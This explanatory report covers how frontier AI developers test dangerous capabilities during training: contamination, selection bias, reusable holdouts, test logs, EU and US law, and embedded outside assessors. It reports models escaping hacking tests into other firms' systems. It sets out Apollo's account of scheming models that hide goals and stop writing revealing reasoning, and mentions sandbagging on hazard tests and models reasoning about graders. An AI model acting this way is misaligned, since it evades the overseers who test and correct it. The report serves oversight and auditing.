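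All of these are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Developers benefit from high scores on general tests of coding or science because those scores attract customers. On hazard tests, they benefit from staying below the alarm threshold, since crossing it brings delays and extra security work. A hazard score can therefore end up too high, which causes false alarms, or too low, which hides real dangers.

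### Test items in the training data

A developer's web crawler may copy a public test's files, or blog posts and solution write-ups that discuss it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that filters for matching text miss paraphrases. A paraphrase can be nearly as useful to a model as the original. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a study in which training on rephrased test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score to GPT-4's level.

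Leaked items usually raise the score. Suppose a checkpoint could solve 25% of a 200-task hacking suite on skill alone, but has memorised the answers to 30 of the tasks. It solves those 30 and a quarter of the rest, for a score of 36%, just above the 35% alarm line in the earlier example. If the leaked text was all in one part of the training data, the score may jump between neighbouring checkpoints, as it would if the model had suddenly become more skilled. Those 30 tasks also can't show any later improvement, because the model already solves them.

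A memorised answer can still be dangerous, though. A model that remembers a working exploit can use it against any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix, so the alarm may be justified even though the score is weak evidence that the model can find new flaws. Remembering the answer to a multiple-choice question has no such use. Evaluators therefore have to check what the model remembered before they dismiss a high score.

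*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leaks in four public base models (models with little or no post-training). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced both the complete question and the reference answer.

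Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval programming problems, including a typo in one of them. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The lower scores may understate the models' ability, since a model could have solved some leaked items without having seen them, but the strict matching rule also misses paraphrased leaks. Even the two least contaminated models reproduced 7% and 9% of HumanEval, which several of the checkpoint studies described earlier used to track progress.

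Hard items are less likely to leak because specialists write them in controlled settings and distribute them less widely (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026). A first success on one of a suite's hardest tasks is therefore often better evidence of a new skill than a rise in the average score.

### Choosing by the scores

Zhang and colleagues describe periodic evaluation as the basis for deciding whether to continue an RL run, revise its set-up or accept a version of the model. But choosing a version by its test results biases the score of the chosen version.

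Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 6.5 points too high. With 100 checkpoints, it would be about 8.8 points too high.

The same thing happens in reverse when staff prefer low hazard scores. If all 20 checkpoints truly solve 38% of the hacking tasks and the developer releases the one with the lowest score, that score will be about 31 or 32%. This puts it below the 35% alarm line even though the model's true rate is above the line and nobody has falsified anything.

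The bias is smaller when every checkpoint attempts the same tasks, because an easy suite then raises all their scores. In Miller's example, where a third of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, the bias from picking the best of 20 checkpoints falls from 6.5 points to 5.3. With five attempts at each task, it falls to 2.4. The developer can remove this part of the bias by rerunning the suite on the chosen checkpoint and reporting only the second score.

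### Training on tasks close to the tests

A developer can also raise a score without using any test items, by training on similar tasks or in the same answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing". Altering the tasks slightly can help detect it. The researchers tested models on 89 software tasks and on versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder.

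Kimi-K3.1-Pro also seemed to reproduce rules that should have been hidden from it. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and a hidden test checked that each voice stayed within a certain range. The instructions didn't mention the ranges, but when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges correctly. An automatic judge found signs of hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3.

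Practice on tasks similar to those in a hazard suite may raise the score more than it raises the model's general hacking ability, which would trigger the alarm early. Safety training can lower the score if the model learns to refuse only questions worded like those in the suite. This is more dangerous because it could prevent an alarm altogether.

### The theory of reused test sets

Statisticians call the bias from repeated choices adaptive overfitting, because each choice depends on earlier results. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how large this bias can get in a machine learning competition with yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers score well above 50% on the reused items, although the contestant knows nothing about the subject. The margin above 50% grows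 in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can also happen without any intention to cheat. In its simulation, an analyst tried to predict a random label from 10,000 random variables. The analyst kept 500 variables that seemed related to the label in both the training data and a holdout set (data kept out of training to check the result), then tested the finished predictor on the same holdout set. The reported accuracy was over 63%, although no predictor could really do better than 50%.

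The reusable holdout limits this bias by putting a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. When the analyst asks about a result, the program compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout score plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

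With enough holdout items, every answer is very likely to be close to the truth. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of items, provided that the number of answers that use up the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of items. But the constants in the proof make the required holdout far too large for a hazard suite. For 500 questions, a budget of ten such answers, an error of at most 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 65 million items. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment, and Thresholdout still prevented the false result with a holdout of 10,000 items.

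Blum and Hardt's simpler remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score on the leaderboard only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best. Contestants therefore can't learn from small fluctuations, which are mostly noise. One version automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

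The Ladder guarantees that the best displayed score is close to the best true score so far, with an error of at most about (log *k* / *n*)<sup>1/3</sup> for *k* submissions and *n* test items. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by about a quarter, while the possible error on an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold. The guarantee applies to each contestant separately. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Several training teams that each query the suite and share what they learn would cause the same problem.

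Neither method fits a hazard suite exactly, because the safety team needs to see every score. But the developer could show the training staff much less. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a test set that returns only yes or no. If training staff learn only whether each of 500 checkpoints has reached the alarm line, and at most three do, there are about 21 million possible sets of answers, or 24 bits of information. The full scores on a 200-task suite could convey up to about 3,800 bits. Staff would therefore have much less to tune against, though with only 200 tasks the scores still aren't guaranteed to be accurate.

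### How much harm reuse has done

In practice, reusing a test set has usually done much less harm than the worst case suggests. By 2019, researchers had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). When other researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, the models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15%, but their ranking barely changed. The researchers attributed most of the fall to differences between the old and new images. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study that also found little overfitting across about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, although Blum and Hardt mention many complaints on Kaggle's forums about overfitting.

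Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested the effect directly by training 36,000 small models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared choosing the best one on the test set with choosing it on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of the 24 cases in their main comparison, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same settings nearly half the time. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from over-tuning in about 60% of the searches it examined.

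One explanation is that models trained for the same benchmark make similar predictions, so testing many of them gives fewer independent chances of a lucky score than their number suggests. Neighbouring checkpoints should make even more similar predictions. Blum and Hardt add that people who act only on clear improvements are in effect already using the Ladder.

Reusing tests is more of a concern for a hazard suite, for two reasons. First, the suite is small. The chance error with 200 tasks is about seven times as large as with 10,000, so selecting on the scores can bias them more. Second, the reassuring studies mainly show that the *ranking* of models survives. An alarm depends on the score itself, and a 5-point bias that leaves the ranking unchanged can still determine whether a checkpoint reaches the alarm threshold.

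### The exploit benchmark that OpenAI rebuilt

ExploitBench partly protects against memorised answers. According to the paper that introduced it, *ExploitBench* (2026), the grader runs each exploit several times with the computer's memory arranged differently, so an exploit that relies on fixed memory addresses fails. But a model can still use a memorised method to write a new exploit.

When Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark, OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the flaws in training. It built an internal version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the browser component that the original benchmark uses, all disclosed between June and August 2026. The model had to use each flaw to run code of its choice, including in official releases of Chrome. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. A limit of 300 turns lowered Sol's score, which rose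 to 11.5% with fewer limits.

The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the new version requires a full break-in. Some of its flaws may not allow one under the test conditions, so 100% may be impossible. Comparing the models is more useful. Astra led Sol by 21.5 points on the old benchmark and by 27.5 on the new one, even using Sol's better result, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole lead. But with only 20 flaws, Astra's score has a standard error of up to 11 points.

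Other tests support the same conclusion. OpenAI also used SRE-Bench, a new test in which models work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks and Sol solved 55.9%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges that use real software and have no planted flaws or set route to a solution. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy ones, compared with 14% for Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%.

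### Defences and their limits

The most obvious defence is to keep the tasks private, as Gray Swan does with its benchmark items so that they stay out of training data. But Angulo and colleagues argue that this closes only one of five routes by which a model can get help with the answers. The model may also have read the sources the author used to write the question, learned of a later event that settled the answer, practised the same type of problem, or found the answer during the test. For example, if a private hacking task is based on a published flaw, the model may have read the public description of that flaw. In an audit of 41 documents that report or discuss test results, none addressed all five routes.

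Fresh tasks help when test material comes from published sources, as in OpenAI's rebuilt benchmark. They have to be newer than everything the model has trained on, including data added in post-training, so tasks that are fresh at the start of a long run may not be by the end. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that recent publication alone does not make a test set clean. A new task can also follow the same pattern as older ones. Angulo and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand how to vary the tasks without changing the skill they test, then reporting scores on both the original and altered versions.

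Test authors can also put a marker string, a long random code, in every file so that developers can find those files and remove them from their training data. This works only if developers search for the code, and it misses paraphrases and copies without the code. If a finished model can complete the code, it has probably seen the test.

The transcripts from testing every checkpoint are another source of leaks. In the earlier example, 100 checkpoints produced 100,000 test sessions. The transcripts contain the tasks and, when the model succeeds, worked solutions. If a developer later trains a model on the output of earlier ones, the transcripts could easily end up in the training data. It makes sense to store them separately, mark each one with the code and exclude them from training by default. Summaries, bug reports and code that staff copy from the transcripts need the same treatment.

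None of this prevents staff from making choices based on the scores. To prevent that, the developer can hide detailed results from the people who train the model and keep a second suite that it runs rarely, perhaps only at full assessments. However, engineers who don't know which task scores changed will find it harder to trace a fault in the training data.

A held-back suite can show whether the regular scores have become inaccurate. If a checkpoint solves 33% of the regular tasks but 47% of equally difficult held-back ones, the regular score is probably too low. With 200 tasks in each suite, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of less than 10 points could be due to chance. Each use also reveals something about the held-back tasks. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, using the old one only for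 routine checks.

OpenAI used related precautions for Astra's safety tests. In one set of attempts to talk the model out of refusing, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model whose output it had not used in training. It also built two of its alignment tests after Astra's training had ended. A suite that runs during training has to be written earlier than that, but a developer can write a new one for the finished model. Even with new tasks, a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI says evaluators can treat results from a model that reasons about how it will be graded much like results from a contaminated test.

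### Repeatedly patching the training

Selection can also happen when a developer responds sensibly to a warning. Suppose a checkpoint gives a bad result, so the developer returns to an earlier one, changes the data and trains again, then tries another change if the bad result comes back. One advocate of outside reviews of training runs argues that this loop optimises against the warning signal, even if each change is reasonable. For example, a developer might notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. After enough rounds, this is hard to distinguish from directly training the model to keep such passages out of its reasoning.

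Suppose a developer keeps changing a model until its score on a dangerous capability test falls below the alarm line. Each change has a 30% chance of removing the dangerous skill, a 10% chance of only hiding it from the test, and a 60% chance of doing neither. Once the score falls below the line, there is a 25% chance that the model still has the skill, because 10 of every 40 changes that lower the score only hide the skill. More rounds of the same test won't reduce that chance.

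Stopping after one attempt would not help, because the model would often still set off the alarm. A better check is to test the patched model with tasks and methods that were not used in deciding to patch it. The developer can use the held-back suite, or fine-tune a copy of the model on related harmless material to see whether the skill comes back.

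## Test logs as evidence for regulators and auditors

When a developer patches a model, retests it and picks among its checkpoints, the final score doesn't show those choices. If the developer logs every test during training, a regulator or auditor can reconstruct them later. The log is good evidence only if it includes the results the developer would rather leave out and outsiders have some reason to believe that nobody has altered it.

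### What each entry should contain

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that reports on frontier tests disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI also wants reports to state which claim the test was meant to address. A log kept during training also has to cover failed tests and what staff did about the results.

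The table shows an invented entry for the 27th of 100 checkpoints in the earlier example, where the alarm line is 35% and the model makes five attempts at each of 200 hacking tasks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | No. 27, at 2.7 units of effective compute; hash of weights 9f3c…e1 |
| Suite | Cyber suite 4.2, 200 tasks; hash 51ab…07 |
| Prompts and tools | Prompt template 7, harness 3.1, no internet access |
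| Budget | 5 attempts per task, up to 50 million tokens each |
| Reference model | 30.4%, against an average of 30.1% so far |
| Score | 36.2% with cheating counted as failure, 37.1% with it counted as success |
| Refusals | 14 of 1,000 attempts |
| Grader | Exact check plus model reviewer 2.0; all outputs stored |
| Failed and discarded runs | 12 time-outs, repeated; one run abandoned after 40 attempts because a tool broke |
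| Transcripts | 1,052 files, including those from failed and discarded runs |
| Alarm | Raised March 14, 09:20; evaluation lead acknowledged it at 09:41 |
| Decision | Restrict access to the weights and repeat on new tasks; reason and names attached |
| Previous entry | Hash c27d…94 |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the weights would produce a different code, so an auditor who later receives a checkpoint can confirm that it is the one in the log.

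That check is possible only if the developer still has the weights. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints would take up 2,000 terabytes. The transcripts from the agent suite in the cost example would need at most about a tenth of that, at four bytes per token. Any stored checkpoint could also be stolen. A reasonable compromise is to keep all the transcripts, but keep weights only for checkpoints that raised an alarm and a regular sample of the others.

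### What a log can and cannot prove

With entries like this one, an auditor can find the first checkpoint that passed a test and the last one before it that failed. The auditor can also see who received the alarm and how long they took to act. Public announcements rarely include this much detail. OpenAI's statements about Astra, for instance, give the day the company reached its preliminary finding, but not when the model's scores began to rise.

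An auditor can sometimes use a log to prove that elicitation was inadequate, but cannot use it to prove that elicitation was adequate. If the log records a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt, an auditor who knows AISI's results can say that the limit was too low for long hacking tasks. Even if the limit was 50 million, the model might have done better with 500 million. In its governance framework, OpenAI treats what testers elicit from a model on one occasion as a lower bound on what the model may do in the real world.

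It is also hard to prove that the log is complete. Suppose the developer runs the suite five times on the 27th checkpoint and logs only the lowest score. If the model's randomness makes scores vary as much as in Miller's example, that score will be about 1.5 points too low on average. Every number in the log would be genuine, but the 36.2% in the table would become 34.7%, just below the alarm line.

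Checking the log against the developer's records of processor use would probably not expose hidden test runs. In the 20-trillion-token example, one run of the agent suite takes about 0.08% of the training compute, so an auditor who can account for compute only to the nearest 1% could miss about 12 hidden runs. A better defence is for the test software to write an entry when a run starts, before anyone knows the score. An abandoned run then leaves a start without a result, which someone has to explain. But staff could still run the tests with other software.

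### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a log of every checkpoint. The table summarises what they require instead.

| Rule | In force | Records and access | Results from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Documentation of training, testing and evaluation results on request; access to the model | Probably covered if the model is later released, otherwise disputed |
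| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Published July 2025 | Evaluation records kept for ten years after release; a report to the EU's AI Office | Covered when the developer's own trigger points call for a test |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Mainly through assessments of internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |

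Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training and testing process and the results of evaluations. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers must evaluate these models, document adversarial testing, and assess risks that may come from the models' development as well as their use. Under Article 92, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of a model and request access through an interface or to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

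The Code of Practice is more specific about evidence and requires companies that sign it to record the key decisions in their risk assessments. The report they give the AI Office when they release a model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. If a test produces 1,000 transcripts, five of them give a reader some idea of what the test involved but are far too few to check the score.

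SB 53 applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. When such a company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A company can redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not give the state a general right to inspect test logs.

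The RAISE Act was originally much closer to a logging law. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for five years after a model was withdrawn. Before signing it that December, the governor negotiated amendments modelled on California's SB 53, which has no such requirement. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

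OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around oversight. A checkpoint that nobody is using yet seems to fall outside it. If so, regulators would learn of an alarm on such a checkpoint only if it fed into a later assessment.

### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

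The first real test of the Commission's powers concerns evaluations that went wrong. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of hacking tests and entered other organisations' systems. An office of the Commission asked both companies for more information in October, according to 第一财经's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese news report. On December 6, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. The incidents involve Hugging Face and three other companies.

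The AI Act may not apply to these tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Article 2 excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The argument for exclusion fits the Hugging Face break-in well, because that incident mainly involved a research model.

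The Commission can respond that Article 55 explicitly mentions risks from a model's development, which would mean little if nothing before release counted. It can also cite its own guidelines of July 2025, which treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run. The exclusion in Article 2 also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape from an isolated environment fits that definition poorly.

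For test logs, the exemption matters most when a developer never releases the model. Once a model is on the market, the developer must document its testing, presumably including tests run during training. A developer that abandons a run after an alarm, or keeps the model for research, has a stronger argument that the Commission cannot demand its logs, even though those could be the logs a regulator most wants to see.

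### Apollo's proposal to inspect training runs

In 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outsiders examine both a finished model and how it changed during training. It calls this a training-run assessment. The aim is to detect scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend while hiding its intentions or abilities.

Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses when to scheme well enough to avoid visibly bad behaviour, and its developers can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A finished model might meet both conditions even if an earlier checkpoint did not. In the scenario Apollo finds most plausible, a model learns during long RL tasks that hiding its goal earns more reward. This is difficult at first, so the model works it out in written reasoning that people can read, but with practice it no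 longer needs to write the reasoning down. As partial evidence, Apollo cites models from OpenAI and Anthropic that reason about their graders in readable text, and do so more as training proceeds.

Apollo gives a somewhat greater than 50% chance that scheming would be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect at the end, but says it is very uncertain. The argument also assumes that developers have not trained models to make their written reasoning look acceptable. If a model became a schemer without ever writing anything revealing, inspecting its checkpoints would not help.

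The proposal has three levels, and each gives the outsider different material.

Checkpoint evaluations need the least access. An outsider can send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run, or can question the checkpoints directly through an interface. Direct access is more useful because the outsider can follow up on anything strange. But Apollo thinks developers could start running outsiders' tests immediately. A developer that already tests every checkpoint would only have to add the outsiders' tests to its pipeline.

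In a data inspection, the outsider looks at fine-tuning examples, RL environments and the model's attempts during training. This can show whether training rewarded the behaviour that a test revealed. Apollo suggests starting by sharing only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or by practising on an old run whose secrets matter less.

A process review covers the developer's decisions. For each change during the training run, the developer records what staff noticed and what they did about it. An outsider can then see how often staff patched the model in response to the same warning. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this patching is acceptable.

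Apollo's tests concern what a model is inclined to do, but the approach could also help with capability scores. If a model learns late in training to underperform on hazard tests, the log may contain a higher score from before then.

### Safety cases and the first embedded assessors

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applied the idea to training in its guidelines of September 28, 2026, but called safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

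OpenAI's training safety guidelines would make an alarm harder to ignore. According to 卜's Chinese news account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff discover a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, they must be ready to pause every run that depends on the case.

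The same guidelines call for tamper-proof storage of all transcripts from RL training, evaluations and agents in internal use, and for auditors to have enough access to check the safety case. As of September, OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines. Anthropic's safety roadmap sets the related goal of keeping centralised records of all critical AI development activities and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models.

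In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says that outside assessors received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the release candidates. Outside access to the surrounding records is newer. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would work inside the company.

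METR will examine OpenAI's largest RL run to date. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether training encourages models to subvert oversight and whether anyone would notice. The team's access includes checkpoints and records of OpenAI's interventions in training, so its work resembles a limited process review. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

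Outside assessors work under substantial restrictions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, old transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions, and decides on any further access. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee will receive the full report, and Transluce will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo has a similar right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

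NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees that the promise was broken but welcomes the choice of assessors, because OpenAI invited them voluntarily. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended in September that such assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Pilots of six weeks and four months are much too short to meet that recommendation. They also concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so none of the four has the specific task of checking OpenAI's log of dangerous capability scores.

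### Making a log hard to alter

The simplest protection is a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash of the one before:

*h*<sub>t</sub> = *H*(entry<sub>t</sub>, *h*<sub>t−1</sub>),

where *H* is the hash function. If someone later changes the entry for the 27th checkpoint, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The developer could recalculate them all, so it has to give the latest hash to an outsider regularly. If it does so every day, it can secretly rewrite at most one day of history. The outsider sees only a meaningless code, which makes this easy to do without revealing secrets. The method is also mature. Web browsers have relied for years on public logs built in a similar way to expose fraudulent security certificates.

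A hash chain preserves whatever someone entered, including a false score. To check the content, an auditor can take a random sample of transcripts and feed each one to the stored checkpoint, which calculates the probability of each token. A transcript from a very different model would contain many low-probability tokens. This check takes much less computing time than generating the transcript again. If 5% of the transcripts were fabricated, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can also regrade the sampled transcripts.

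Rerunning the whole suite is a weaker check, because the model's answers vary between runs. With five attempts at each of the same 200 tasks, the scores from two runs could easily differ by 3.6 points without any falsification. An auditor who got 36% could not conclude that a developer had falsified a logged score of 34%, even though the alarm line falls between the two scores.

Attested hardware could make false entries harder to create. Some recent processors can sign a statement of which software they are running, and that software can add hashes of the weights and results to the statement. Cloud companies already sell this protection for running models. Agent tests are harder to cover because the tools, the target computers and often the grader run on other machines, which all need the same protection. Researchers with physical access have also extracted signing keys from some secure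 processors, and developers have that access to their own machines. For now, combining a hash chain with spot checks by an auditor seems more practical, with attested hardware added later.

### Secrets, hazardous transcripts and legal risk

Developers have good reason to protect their logs. Apollo Research separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as a large collection of the model's written reasoning, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as a new training method. Developers can protect the first kind by keeping auditors on company machines and limiting how much data leaves them. Auditors can remember the second kind, so developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements. A capability log contains fewer such secrets than the training data does, because an auditor can check a score without knowing how the developer trained the model.

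Transcripts of successful hazard tests are a more serious problem because they may contain working exploits for unpatched flaws or detailed help with a biological weapon. The developer could give regulators the scores, settings, decisions and hashes, and keep the transcripts in a secure store where a few cleared specialists could read them. The specialists could use the hashes to confirm that they had the right files. Disclosure rules can also delay what reaches the public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for an unpatched flaw but harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct.

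Legal exposure may be the hardest objection to answer. A log showing who saw an alarm, and when, gives a regulator or an injured party evidence against the developer. A company that tests only before release creates fewer such records, so lawyers may advise testing less or writing less down. A log can also protect a careful company. SB 53 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith, which a complete log would help to show. A company that expects to look careless is still better off without a log. A law could remove that advantage by requiring the same records from every large developer and setting a lower penalty when a company recorded an alarm promptly and acted on it.

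Auditors also need staff who will explain the log entries. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, which they dispute. One of the three had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that fear and unclear rules now weaken accountability to third parties. An engineer who is unsure whether talking to an auditor is allowed may only repeat what is already in the log.
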